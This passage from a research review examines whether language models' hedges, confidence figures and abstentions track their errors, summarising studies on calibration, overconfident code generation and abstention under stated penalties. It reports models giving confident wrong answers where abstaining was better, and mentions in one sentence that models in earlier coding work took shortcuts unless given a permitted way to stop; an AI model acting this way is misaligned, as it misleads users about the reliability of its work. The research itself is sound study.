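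These results are compatible because hedges were rare. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time, compared with 44% for all answers. Most answers had no hedge, and 40% of those were still wrong. Discarding every hedged answer would remove 128 wrong answers, but also 72 right ones.

The AUROC shows the same thing. In random pairs of one wrong and one right answer, only the wrong answer has a hedge about 22% of the time, and only the right one does about 8% of the time. The other 70% of pairs are ties, which count as half, so the AUROC is about 0.57. Sadi and colleagues report 0.56, using a scale that also separates plain statements from emphatic ones such as "definitely".

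Taking a detail out of the question made unhedged answers much less reliable. The models asked for clarification or declined about a third of the time and otherwise guessed what the question referred to. Of those guesses, 52.0% were wrong, compared with 39.1% of answers to the full questions. Models hedged wrong answers only slightly more often when the question was incomplete (27.3%, compared with 22.3% for full questions), and the difference could be due to chance. They also hedged right answers more often (16.4%, up from 8.2%). These rates imply that about 35% of unhedged answers were wrong when the question was complete and 49% when it wasn't. Models mentioned the missing context or stated what they had assumed in only 27 of the 471 answers to incomplete questions, though either would have helped the user more than "probably".

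The share of wrong answers that had no hedge ranged from 60.8% for Gemma 4 31B to 82.5% for Nemotron 3 Super. It was 80.0% for gpt-oss-120b, the larger version of GPT-OSS-20B. Gemma's low figure doesn't by itself mean its hedges are more informative.

These results depend on a large correction to the labels. Before the analysis, the researchers reviewed 468 replies that seemed to ask for clarification or refuse, and relabelled 247 of them as abstentions. Of those 247, 238 were replies to incomplete questions. Most had counted as wrong answers. A typical one began "I'm not sure which team you're referring to", which sounds like a hedge but gives no answer. If all 247 had been counted as hedged errors, the models would have seemed to hedge at most 49% of their wrong answers, instead of 24.7%. An AI system assisted with the review, but the researchers published every changed label beside the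 original. An earlier version of the paper used the uncorrected labels, so its figures are out of date.

Some of the remaining errors are also debatable. Fourteen questions referred to answer options that the models never saw ("Which of the following..."), and more than 90% of the attempted answers to them were wrong even in the full version. Some of the 390 unhedged errors may have contained a mild warning such as "likely", which the rubric doesn't count as a hedge. Neither problem seems large enough that correcting it would raise the AUROC from 0.56 to a useful level.

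Where a hedge appears matters because people react to it. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment that placed hedges on exactly the turns where the system was wrong. Users then accepted 34% of those turns, down from 59%, while their acceptance of correct turns did not change significantly (79% to 74%). In a second design, some hedges were on correct turns. There, hedging lowered users' ratings of how likely a turn was to be correct more when the turn was correct (from 82 to 59 out of 100) than when it was wrong (from 62 to 52). More than a third of the unprompted hedges that Sadi and colleagues counted were on right answers.

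### Do hedges match internal uncertainty?

A model's hedges could be a poor guide to its errors for two reasons. Its internal uncertainty may be no higher when it is wrong than when it is right, so hedges that reflect it would not mark the errors. Or its uncertainty may be higher when it is wrong but not affect its wording. Researchers call hedging faithful if it matches the model's internal confidence, whether or not the answer is right. A model that has high internal confidence in a false date and states it without a hedge is therefore faithful, even though the user gets no warning of the error.

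Earlier work mostly pointed to the second reason. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Zhou and colleagues that deployed models tended not to express uncertainty even when they were wrong. The 2026 paper itself tracked a small language model of classical Chinese through training and found an internal signal of uncertainty that never appeared in the model's text. In 2024, Yona and colleagues proposed measuring the gap between how decisive a model's wording is and how confident the model is internally, and most later studies build on their measure.

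Internal confidence isn't directly visible, so these studies estimate it. The most common method is to ask the model the same question many times. If a model dates a battle to 1415 and nine of ten further replies don't contradict this, its estimated confidence is 0.9. This method needs no access to the model's internals, but it measures consistency rather than correctness. A model that makes the same mistake every time is assigned a confidence of 1, and such mistakes are common. In Mehta's study, for example, GPT-5 gave five similar wrong repairs for many of the bugs.

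Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether models use hedging phrases consistently, even if they don't use them as people do. A model might say "perhaps" where a person would say "almost certainly", but if it did so consistently, a reader who learned its usage could still infer its confidence. Liu and Cohan told 13 models to use at most one hedging phrase per sentence when uncertain, so the models were hedging on instruction. They then calculated the average internal confidence for each phrase, separately for each of 11 datasets.

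The phrases' averages were close together. Within a dataset, their standard deviation was between 8% and 29% of their mean, depending on the model. For GPT-5 it was 16%, so if the mean were 0.7, a phrase's average would typically differ from it by about 0.11. The confidence behind individual sentences covered nearly the whole range from 0 to 1, but the models' choice of phrase mostly didn't reflect those differences.

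The table shows how consistently five of the models used each phrase at the same level of confidence. The first two columns give the average gap between a phrase's usual confidence and the model's confidence when it used the phrase again, in the same dataset or a different one. The last two show how closely the order of the phrases by confidence matched across datasets, where 1 means complete agreement and 0 means none.

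| Model | Gap, same dataset | Gap, different dataset | Agreement on order, plain statements included | Agreement on order, hedges only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.27 |

For four of the five models, the order of the hedges changes a lot from one dataset to another. The order looks fairly stable when the absence of a hedge is counted as one of the phrases, but much of the agreement comes from including it. A user can probably learn something from whether such a model hedged, but much less from whether it wrote "perhaps" or "probably".

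For several models, the same phrase also reflected higher confidence on datasets where the model was more accurate (correlations above 0.6). "Probably" therefore implies more confidence in reply to an easy quiz question than to a hard one, and the user may not know which kind they have asked.

### Mathematics and long reasoning

Models that write out their reasoning have many more places to hedge. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) scored individual reasoning steps from seven models, not all of them reasoning models, on five problem sets of varying difficulty. A judge model rated how decisively each step was worded, from 0 to 1. The researchers estimated the model's internal confidence in three ways: from its hidden activity combined with its token probabilities, from the token probabilities alone, and from how often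 it produced a consistent step when continuing ten times from the same point.

The table shows two of the models on AIME (competition mathematics) and HLE (expert questions from many fields).

| Model and problems | Accuracy | Decisiveness of wording | Confidence, hidden activity | Confidence, token probabilities | Confidence, repeated steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B, AIME | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
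| DeepSeek-R1-8B, HLE | 0.06 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| QwQ-32B, AIME | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| QwQ-32B, HLE | 0.11 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.70 |

The wording became less decisive on the harder problems, but accuracy fell much more. DeepSeek's accuracy dropped by 57 points between the two sets, while the decisiveness of its wording dropped by only 15. This gap is partly due to what the study scored, since a solution can have nine sound steps and one mistake that makes the answer wrong. But the internal estimates didn't fall much either, which suggests that the wording is not the only problem. On the mathematics, DeepSeek also sounded more certain than QwQ although it was right much less often, so tone is a poor basis for choosing between models.

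Gani and colleagues score the faithfulness of a step as 1 − |D − C|, where D is its decisiveness and C its estimated confidence. The two models averaged between 0.66 and 0.78, depending on how confidence was estimated. Scores in this range don't by themselves show that decisiveness tracks confidence, because a model whose decisiveness was always 0.5 would average 0.75 if its confidence were spread evenly between 0 and 1. The three estimates also put QwQ's average confidence on the same HLE text at 0.82, 0.61 and 0.70, so whether its words count as faithful depends partly on which estimate a researcher chooses.

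Training a model to reason did not by itself make its wording more faithful to its internal confidence. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), a survey, lists a prompting method called MetaFaith among those that bring the two closer, but when Gani and colleagues tried MetaFaith prompts on reasoning models, the benefit largely disappeared.

Counts of hedging words in models' reasoning have some relation to errors. In *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026), reasoning that led to wrong answers on a set of visual puzzles had about 0.44 more hedging words per thousand characters than reasoning that led to right ones, after allowing for length, model and puzzle. That is roughly one extra hedge in every 2,300 characters, which a reader would hardly notice. On a second task the estimated difference was larger, but so uncertain that it could have been zero. *LLM Reasoning Predicts When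 Models Are Right* (2026) studied models that labelled classroom talk and explained their labels. Words such as "might" and "could" and phrases such as "I think" and "I realize" were more common in explanations of wrong labels. As with the unprompted hedges on factual questions, wrong answers had more hedging on average, but the amount of hedging in individual right and wrong answers can still overlap a great deal.

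### Hedges and percentages given on request

Whether a model hedges unprompted depends on its habits as well as its uncertainty. A model trained to write crisply may leave out a "probably" that it would add if asked. A user can avoid this problem by asking for a confidence figure with every answer. If the model can produce a meaningful figure, it will also show more levels of confidence than the presence or absence of a hedge.

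In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) compared the two kinds of request with two internal measures, the probability the model assigned to the letter of its answer and the share of ten repeated answers that agreed. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each of seven languages. To give hedges a numerical value, they asked up to ten native speakers of each language how confident an AI model seemed when it used various expressions, and kept the whole range of replies instead of a single number.

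The main measure for comparing the four signals was calibration error. This is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, with larger groups given more weight. If a model gives 90% confidence on a hundred answers and gets 60 right, that group's gap is 30 points. The probability of the answer letter had the smallest error, followed by repeated answers, hedges and stated percentages. When stating percentages, models tended to give round figures such as 25%, 50% and 75%, and sometimes gave a confidence below 25% on four-option questions, where a blind guess would be right a quarter of the time.

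The comparison slightly disadvantages hedges. Each hedge has a range of interpretations, so it is spread over several confidence groups, which adds error even if its average meaning is exactly right. Hedges still do better than percentages, so that part of the ranking is probably reliable.

The advantage of internal probabilities over verbal hedges is less certain outside multiple choice. When Terranova and colleagues removed the options and had a few mid-sized models write their own answers, the average probability of the words in an answer had a calibration error of 0.54, and the hedges the models were asked to give had an error of 0.49. Both are very poor. A high probability for a written answer may mean only that the phrasing is natural.

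Calibration error also differs from AUROC. A model that gives 90% confidence when it is right and 80% when it is wrong has a perfect AUROC, but it is badly calibrated because every answer it rates at 80% is wrong. Someone with many of its past answers could correct the numbers, but an ordinary user sees one answer at a time and has to read "80%" as an 80% chance of being right.

Speakers of different languages also interpret the same kind of hedge differently. Italian and Hindi speakers judged very tentative phrases to be more confident than speakers of the other languages did, and Japanese speakers judged strong phrases to be less confident. A model that translates its English hedges word for word could be well calibrated in one language and misleading in another.

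*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) also found that asking helps. Most models' hedges were poorly calibrated under default prompts and improved with explicit instructions or further training. After such training, one small Qwen model's hedges did better than stated percentages on a set of short factual questions. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) matches each hedge to measured confidence, using averages of how people interpret common expressions from "impossible" to "definite". This can make hedges faithful to the model's confidence, but they mark errors only if the model is less confident when it is wrong.

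### Code that fails with high confidence

Small models often fail that condition in programming. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* examined token confidence rather than hedging words in four models with seven or eight billion parameters. Token confidence is the average probability that a model gave to each piece of the program it wrote. On HumanEval+, a set of 164 short programming tasks, CodeLlama's average confidence was 0.962 for programs that passed the tests and 0.956 for programs that failed. For one task, a correct program that compared every pair of items in a list and a faulty one that compared only neighbours had nearly the same confidence.

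The researchers also tried 17 measures of uncertainty taken while the model wrote its answer or afterward, including disagreement between repeated attempts and a judge model's assessment. On HumanEval+ and a second set of short tasks, the best measure for each model had an AUROC between 0.60 and 0.70, but the best measure varied by model and task set. Choosing the right one would require test results that a user doesn't have.

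On BigCodeBench, a larger set of 1,140 tasks that make heavy use of software libraries, two of the models were more confident when they failed. CodeLlama's average confidence was 0.956 on failing programs and 0.943 on passing ones. None of the 10% of its programs with the highest confidence passed, compared with 6.5% of all its programs. If CodeLlama had hedged more when its token confidence was lower, its hedges would have steered users towards the broken programs.

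On easier tasks, confidence sometimes helped identify correct programs. Keeping only the 10% of CodeLlama's programs with the highest confidence raised the share that passed from 46% to 66% on the second set of short tasks, but the same rule had no effect on OpenCoder's pass rate. All four models are far weaker than current coding agents, whose token confidence might track their errors better.

The study also found that the models' hidden activity differed systematically between passing and failing programs, and that token confidence did not reflect this difference. The researchers call this exploratory, but it suggests that a model may contain information about its errors that doesn't appear in its words or its output probabilities.

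## Do models hold back when told what a wrong answer costs?

A hedge leaves the user to decide whether to rely on an answer, whereas a stated scoring rule makes the model decide whether to give one. The model must judge how likely its answer is to be right and abstain if the risk is too high given the stakes. Researchers have tested this with mathematics, medical, science and short factual questions. Stating a rule often changes how much a model abstains, but the size of the penalty usually affects this far less than it should.

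### The break-even probability

In the earlier example of a scoring rule, a wrong answer lost one point. If it loses L points instead, while a right answer still earns one and abstaining nothing, an answer with probability p of being right earns p − L(1 − p) points on average. Answering beats abstaining when this is more than zero:

p − L(1 − p) > 0

p(1 + L) > L

p > L/(1 + L)

The last line gives the correctness threshold for any penalty. At the threshold, the gains from L right answers equal the loss from one wrong answer. The table applies the threshold to an answer that is 80% likely to be right.

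| Points lost for a wrong answer (L) | Correctness threshold | Average score of an answer that is 80% likely to be right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | +0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | +0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −1.0 |
| 100 | 99.01% | −19.2 |

A rule can also reward abstaining instead of punishing errors. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0 and abstaining earns t, then answering has the higher expected score when p is greater than t. Subtracting t from all three scores and dividing by 1 − t gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, which is the penalty rule with L = t/(1 − t). Giving 75% of the credit for abstaining is therefore equivalent to taking away three points for an error. Differences in score look smaller under the reward rule, though. When t is 0.9, a right answer earns only 0.1 more than abstaining, compared with 1 more under the penalty rule.

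Researchers can't observe p directly, but they can check some consequences of the rule. As L rises, a model that follows the rule should answer the same number of questions or fewer. It should also never answer a question at a high penalty after declining it at a lower one, provided the penalty doesn't change its estimate of p. If the total score is below zero, the model's accuracy on the questions it attempted was below the threshold, and it would have scored higher by abstaining on everything. But a negative total doesn't show whether the model ignored the rule or followed it while overestimating its accuracy.

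### Writing the rule into the question

Most existing benchmarks give no credit for abstaining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, propose adding the scoring rule to these benchmarks' questions. They call a question with a stated rule an open rubric. In the version they tested, the prompt instructs the model to abstain if its probability of being correct is below a given percentage, and states that abstaining earns that percentage of the credit. When errors carry no penalty, the prompt instructs the model never to abstain.

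They compare models with students, who know whether they are taking an exam and how it scores wrong answers, and who guess more in exams than in daily life. They argue that language models are always in exam mode because developers judge them mainly by accuracy. A model that was told the scoring rules could guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and hold back when the penalty is high.

An open rubric is itself a test framing, so a good result under it is weak evidence about ordinary use. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold. The rule also ignores hedging. A wrong answer of "It's probably 418" loses as many points as "418", so adding "probably" doesn't improve a model's score. Kalai and colleagues would like scoring to cover such phrases.

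The first results show how much an instruction can change how often a model abstains. The table gives the percentage of each kind of reply from two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, many of them obscure. Each model was tested with no rule and with an instruction never to abstain.

| Model and prompt | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, no rule | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 |
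| GPT-5-mini, never abstain | 21.8 | 76.7 | 1.5 |
| o4-mini, no rule | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 |
| o4-mini, never abstain | 20.2 | 79.3 | 0.4 |

With no rule, o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers. GPT-5-mini overtook it when told to guess, but its right answers rose by only 5.8 points while its wrong answers rose by 55.9. Only about 9% of the extra answers were right, compared with 43% of the answers it gave when free to abstain. So its abstentions had mostly been on questions it would have got wrong, which is what a user would want.

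In the main case study, Kalai and colleagues gave SimpleQA to four leading models of the time, with stated thresholds of 0, 50%, 75% and 90% (L = 0, 1, 3 and 9). With one exception, the models abstained more as the threshold rose. The table gives average scores at L = 1, where each wrong answer cancels out a right one. In the two columns with a check, the model answers twice and then judges whether its answers agree. If they don't, the system abstains.

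| Model | No rule | Rule stated | Check, no rule | Check, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Stating the scoring rule helped every model at L = 1, and Grok 4 most. The models held back more as the penalty for a wrong answer (L) rose, but not enough to avoid negative scores at L = 3 and L = 9, where all four would have done better by always abstaining. They gave fewer than three right answers for each wrong one at L = 3, and fewer than nine at L = 9.

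The check suggests some of these errors were avoidable. For Gemini and GPT-5, using the check without stating a rule gave a higher score than stating the rule without the check, and for the other two models it did about as well. Disagreement between a model's two answers evidently contains information about its errors that the model doesn't fully use when deciding whether to abstain. However, the check needs three calls to the model instead of one.

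Kalai and colleagues also report that once the rule was stated, the check improved scores at every penalty, including zero. At zero, however, the model chose the better of its two answers and never abstained, so the improvement there shows that a second attempt can raise accuracy, not that a model can abstain without lowering its score. They also ran each model with its default settings, so the table is not a fair ranking of the four models.

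### Penalties in mathematics, medicine and science

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, found that models responded much less to penalties. They tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, on 1,319 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, 1,273 medical exam questions from MedQA and 448 graduate-level science questions from GPQA. In every prompt, they asked for step-by-step reasoning and allowed "I don't know" as a reply. They stated no penalty in one version of the prompt. In the other four, they told the model that a wrong answer would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points and that it should maximise its expected reward, so the model had to work out how confident it should be before answering.

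On GSM8K, abstention stayed close to zero at every penalty. On MedQA, none of the 11 models abstained under any of the five versions of the prompt, in about 70,000 replies. On GPQA, however, GPT-4o abstained on 4.9% of the questions when the prompt stated no penalty and on 20.8% when it stated a 100-point penalty for an error (22 and 93 of the 448 questions). DeepSeek-Chat's rate rose from 1.6% to 10.9%. Reasoning models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 did no better than the others and were sometimes among the least responsive to the penalty.

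Whether a model should have abstained depends on its accuracy. The next table shows the average score the least and most accurate models on each set would get by answering every question. Abstaining on every question would score zero.

| Questions | Accuracy | L = 1 | L = 5 | L = 25 | L = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 85% to 96% | +0.70 to +0.92 | +0.10 to +0.76 | −2.90 to −0.04 | −14.2 to −3.0 |
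| MedQA | 64% to 94% | +0.28 to +0.88 | −1.16 to +0.64 | −8.36 to −0.56 | −35.4 to −5.1 |
| GPQA | 24% to 74% | −0.52 to +0.48 | −3.56 to −0.56 | −18.8 to −5.8 | −75.8 to −25.3 |

On GSM8K, all 11 models were accurate enough that answering every question scored better than always abstaining when the penalty for a wrong answer was 1 or 5. At 25, the most accurate model roughly broke even and the others lost points. At 100, every model lost heavily. A near-zero abstention rate is therefore a clear mistake only at the two highest penalties. Mohamadi and colleagues describe the models as blind to penalties, but at half of their penalty settings on GSM8K, such a model would behave the same as a sensible one that knows it is usually right.

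Even at a low penalty, a model could score higher by abstaining on the few problems it is likely to get wrong, if it could identify them. At a penalty of L = 5, a model with 90% accuracy scores 0.40 if it answers everything. It would score 0.65 if it abstained on half of the problems it would get wrong and answered the rest.

The medical and science results are stronger evidence that models don't respond properly to penalties. The weakest model on MedQA got 36% of the questions wrong and still never abstained, even when the penalty for a wrong answer was 100 points. (Mohamadi and colleagues state that every model's MedQA score was negative at penalties of 5 or more. This can't be right, because the model with the lowest error rate, 6%, would score +0.64 at a penalty of 5.) On GPQA, with a penalty of 5, all 11 models would have scored higher by abstaining on every question than by answering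 every question. GPT-4o did respond to the penalty there, but it still answered nearly four in five questions when the penalty was 100.

Very high penalties also make scores very sensitive to errors in the answer key. If 1% of the keys are wrong and the penalty is 100, someone who solves every problem correctly scores 0.99 − 100 × 0.01 = −0.01, which is worse than leaving the page blank. One published example suggests that this is a practical problem. In the test question, Adrien used to earn $40,000, 30% more than Lylah. His salary has since risen by 40%, both salaries "increased simultaneously", and the task is to find their current total. DeepSeek-V3 wrote that the problem was ambiguous and that "I don't know" was the safest reply at a penalty of 5, then answered 99,076.92.

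The study counts that answer as wrong, but it is right if both salaries rose by 40%, which seems to be the intended reading. Lylah earned 40,000 / 1.3 = 30,769.23, and 1.4 × (40,000 + 30,769.23) = 99,076.92. In another example, with 25 points at stake, DeepSeek-R1 abstained on a sum about kittens because "now" could mean during the phone call in the story or afterwards. The intended answer is almost certainly 7 + 21 + 12 = 40. With a threshold of 96%, even a small doubt about what the question means can justify abstaining.

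### An "I abstain" line and a higher threshold

Most of these experiments change only the penalty, in prompts that already mention abstaining. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, separately varied the penalty and whether the prompt offered abstention. The main models were 12 checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different stages of training) from four open model families, with three to eight billion parameters. Moon gave them 500 short factual questions, either with no rule or with the rule of Kalai and colleagues at a threshold of 50%, 75% or 90%. Each prompt appeared with and without an extra line telling the model to reply with only its answer or with "I abstain".

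The table shows the percentage of questions on which the models abstained. Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 are larger models from a supplementary test.

| Model | Extra line | No rule | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 checkpoints | No | 4 | 24 | 20 | 19 |
| | Yes | 54 | 93 | 91 | 92 |
| OLMo 3 7B, released version | No | 12 | 80 | 70 | 68 |
| | Yes | 58 | 97 | 97 | 98 |
| Tulu 3 8B, released version | No | 2 | 8 | 4 | 3 |
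| | Yes | 23 | 82 | 76 | 78 |
| Qwen3-14B | No | 7 | 19 | 17 | 19 |
| | Yes | 42 | 63 | 66 | 66 |
| Phi-4 | No | 6 | 17 | 16 | 14 |
| | Yes | 18 | 38 | 40 | 41 |

At a threshold of 75%, the extra line raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by only 0.8 percentage points with the line and 5.5 points without it. Both changes are in the wrong direction, since a higher threshold should never make a model answer more.

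The extra line accounts for most of the abstention, and the number in the rule for almost none of it. With the line, the models abstained on 91% of questions under the 75% rule, just as often when they needed to be only 50% sure, and on more than half when there was no rule. A researcher who tested only the 75% rule with the line could therefore overestimate the effect of the rule.

A model that abstains often can also withhold many right answers. At the 50% threshold with the extra line, the released OLMo 3 declined 483 of the 500 questions. When Moon told it never to abstain, it got 32% of those 483 right, so it had withheld about 155 right answers. A model that followed the rule and could identify its reliable answers would have given most of them.

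If OLMo 3's confidence in nearly all its answers was below 50%, it was correct to decline them at every threshold. It would be underconfident but still following the rule. Moon accepts that most decisions made with the extra line are consistent with this. Prompts without the line provide better evidence against rule-following. Across five thresholds from 50% to 99%, checkpoints made decisions that no fixed level of confidence could justify, such as declining at one threshold and answering at a higher one. This happened on an average of 13.5% of questions per checkpoint, and on 40.1% in the worst case. Some of these reversals may be noise, or the stated threshold may have changed the model's confidence.

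With the extra line, abstention was already 93% at the lowest threshold, so it had little room to rise. This can't be the whole explanation, because four of the supplementary models abstained on only 38% to 66% of the questions with the line, and a higher threshold raised their rates by at most 3.4 percentage points.

Moon also reworded the 75% rule in several ways, without the "I abstain" line. The results differed by a surprising amount, given that most versions set the same threshold.

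| Instruction | Average abstention |
|---|---|
| Say "I don't know" if you do not know (no threshold) | 55% |
| Reply "I don't know" below 75%, with points for each outcome | 35% |
| Answer only above 75%, since mistakes lose 3 points and "I don't know" earns 0 | 24% |
| Rule of Kalai and colleagues | 20% |
| Answer only above 75%, otherwise abstain | 10% |
| Rule of Kalai and colleagues, with a request for a few words | 9% |

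The three instructions that produced the most abstention all give the model the words "I don't know", while the other three only tell it to abstain. The most effective one includes no threshold or points. This pattern resembles the earlier coding results, where models took far fewer shortcuts once they had a permitted way to stop. Asking for a short reply cut abstention by more than half, so models may make more confident errors on a benchmark simply because it asks for brief answers.

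These rates depend on what counts as abstaining. Moon used a language model as the grader, and it counted any reply with no real attempt at an answer as an abstention, even if the reply didn't explicitly abstain. Under the original rule, undeclared abstentions made up 7.7% of replies and declared ones 12.7%. For three of the four model families, nearly all abstentions were undeclared, so counting them with a word list would have given rates close to zero. In a blind check on 240 random replies, the grader agreed with human-adjudicated labels on 97.1%, compared with 83.8% for a simple program that matched words and known answers.

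All 12 checkpoints scored below zero at the 75% threshold under the original rule, but a positive score was hard to achieve. The checkpoints got only 35% to 61% of the questions right even when told never to abstain, and a model with accuracy that low must judge its own answers very well to stay above zero.

### When the model is told how likely it is to be right

A model could fail to follow the rule because it can't estimate its chance of being right, or because it doesn't compare that estimate with the threshold. To separate these causes, Moon included the estimate in the prompt. The prompt showed a checkpoint its own earlier answer to a question, the probability that this answer was correct, and the rule, then asked it to give the answer or abstain. With a stated probability of 70%, for example, the checkpoint should answer under a 50% rule and abstain under a 90% rule.

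Moon scored the responses on a scale where 1 means the model switches exactly as the rule requires and 0 means the threshold makes no difference. The 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037. A model that responds gradually instead of switching at a sharp cut-off would typically still score about 0.22.

This points to a failure to apply the threshold, but the evidence is clear only for OLMo 3. The Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 families gave their own assessment of the answer about as much weight as the stated probability, so they may not have accepted that probability as correct. The fourth family, OLMo 2, hardly responded to the stated probability.

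The average improved to 0.182 when the prompt left out the question and the answer and said only that the model had a candidate answer to a quiz question. The Tulu 3 checkpoints scored between 0.30 and 0.51. According to Moon, Wu and colleagues (2025) saw a similar pattern in larger models on multiple-choice questions with stated rewards and penalties. Those models declined to answer more often as the penalty grew, but they still departed from the best policy. They chose better when the decision was presented on its own, or when the prompt broke it into giving an answer, estimating confidence and working out the expected score.

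A model that can compare a probability with a threshold doesn't necessarily do so when answering real questions. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 and Phi-4 scored 0.31 in the version that showed the answer, which suggests that they could apply a threshold to a given probability. These scores are rough because each comes from only 20 questions. Yet with the "I abstain" line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased abstention on real questions by only 3.4 points for Qwen3-14B and 2.6 points for Phi-4.

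A program can also compare the model's confidence with the threshold. Moon asked each checkpoint whether its answer was correct, took the probability it gave to "True", and adjusted this using the known right answers. The program then released the answer only if the adjusted figure was above the threshold, so raising the threshold could never increase the number of answers. At 50%, this method clearly worked better than the "I abstain" line. It released answers to 46% of the questions, and 71% of those answers were right. With the line, the models answered 7% of the questions, and 82% of those answers were right. The program's total score was higher despite its lower accuracy because it withheld far fewer right answers.

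The advantage didn't last at higher thresholds, and at 75% the two methods were too close to separate. The adjustment also has to suit the questions. When Moon fitted it on one set of trivia questions and applied it to a set on more obscure subjects, the program answered too often at 75% and scored worse than it would have by always abstaining. At 50%, at least, the models had usable information about their own accuracy that their decisions under the stated rule didn't reflect.

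### Why the experiments disagree

Moon also summarises other experiments with stated rules, whose results seem contradictory at first. RiskEval, by Wang and colleagues (2026), found that abstention barely changed with the stated penalty, as was true for most models Mohamadi and colleagues tested. Kumaran and colleagues (2026) found that large models abstained more as the instructed threshold rose, as did the four models Kalai and colleagues tested. But Kumaran and colleagues also found that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of the questions at a threshold of 10%, where nearly any plausible guess is worth giving.

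GPT-4o is the most instructive case because it appears in two of these studies. Kumaran and colleagues found that it abstained far too much at a threshold of 10%, while Mohamadi and colleagues found that it abstained far too little at a threshold of 99%. A fixed tendency to be overconfident or timid can't explain both results. They could occur if the model starts from a moderate rate of abstention and adjusts it in the right direction, but by too little. Differences between the questions or the prompts could also explain them.

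Whether models abstain depends partly on the questions. Mohamadi and colleagues tested the same models on MedQA and GPQA, with the same penalties and "I don't know" option, and found abstentions only on GPQA. They suggest that harder questions make it easier for a model to detect its own uncertainty. But difficulty can't be the only factor, because the weakest models on MedQA were less accurate than the best models on GPQA and still never abstained.

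Differences between models explain another part. Moon gave the released versions of the four small families 200 questions from a revised edition of SimpleQA, using the same rule as Kalai and colleagues. They scored below zero at 75% and 90%, as the four leading models had, but unlike the leading models, none abstained detectably more at 90% than at 75%. Since the questions were so similar and the wording was the same, the most likely reason for this difference is that the larger models are better at using the number in the rule. But size alone doesn't guarantee this ability, as two open models with 32 billion parameters barely changed how often they abstained between thresholds. One of them, OLMo 2 32B, still scored well above zero at 75%.

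The evidence mostly suggests that giving models the option to abstain matters more than the stakes. Moon reports that Kim and Jung (2026) tested multiple-choice questions with no valid option, where abstaining was the only good reply. An instruction to abstain changed behaviour more than the size of the penalty did. Ling and colleagues (2026) found that adding an "Unknown" option to true-or-false questions inflated abstention. In I-CALM, Zong and colleagues (2026) found that an explicit "I don't know" instruction made the small model Llama-3-8B stop answering most questions.

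I-CALM also found that models responded much more to a reward for abstaining than to a penalty for errors. This seems to conflict with Moon's results, because the threshold in Kalai and colleagues' rule is a reward for abstaining, and raising it had almost no effect. Moon's explanation is that models respond to whether abstaining is rewarded but respond little to the size of the reward. If so, introducing a reward will have a large effect, but raising it from 50% to 90% credit will have hardly any.

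But telling a model that it may abstain doesn't always make it do so. Every prompt in the study by Mohamadi and colleagues allowed "I don't know" as a reply, yet the models almost never used it on GSM8K and MedQA. One difference from Moon's experiment is that these prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning and ended by telling the model to "provide an answer" that maximises the reward. A model that has just reasoned its way to a number or a diagnosis has a definite answer, and the instruction invites the model to give it. The small models in Moon's experiment had to recall an obscure fact without writing out any reasoning, and the extra line presented "I abstain" as an equal alternative to answering. None of these studies tested one model on the same questions with both kinds of prompt, so they don't show how much of the gap between 0% and 91% comes from the wording.

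## Why does training favour guessing, and can it teach abstention?

A model that answers a medical question despite a 100-point penalty may be following a habit from training that a prompt can't easily override. Kalai and colleagues explain this habit by how models are trained and judged. Pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a very large body of text, produces false statements even if the text contains none. Developers then judge the model mainly by its accuracy, so a model that guesses scores higher than one that admits it doesn't know.

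### Errors from pretraining

To show that imitation alone leads to errors, Kalai and colleagues compare writing true statements with a task that looks easier, judging whether a given statement is true. Half the statements in their imagined test are true ones from the training text, and half are random picks from all plausible falsehoods. A language model can take this test without further training. It calls a statement true if it gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible falsehoods. They prove that

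share of the model's own statements that are false ≥ 2 × share of test statements it misjudges − |V|/|E| − δ

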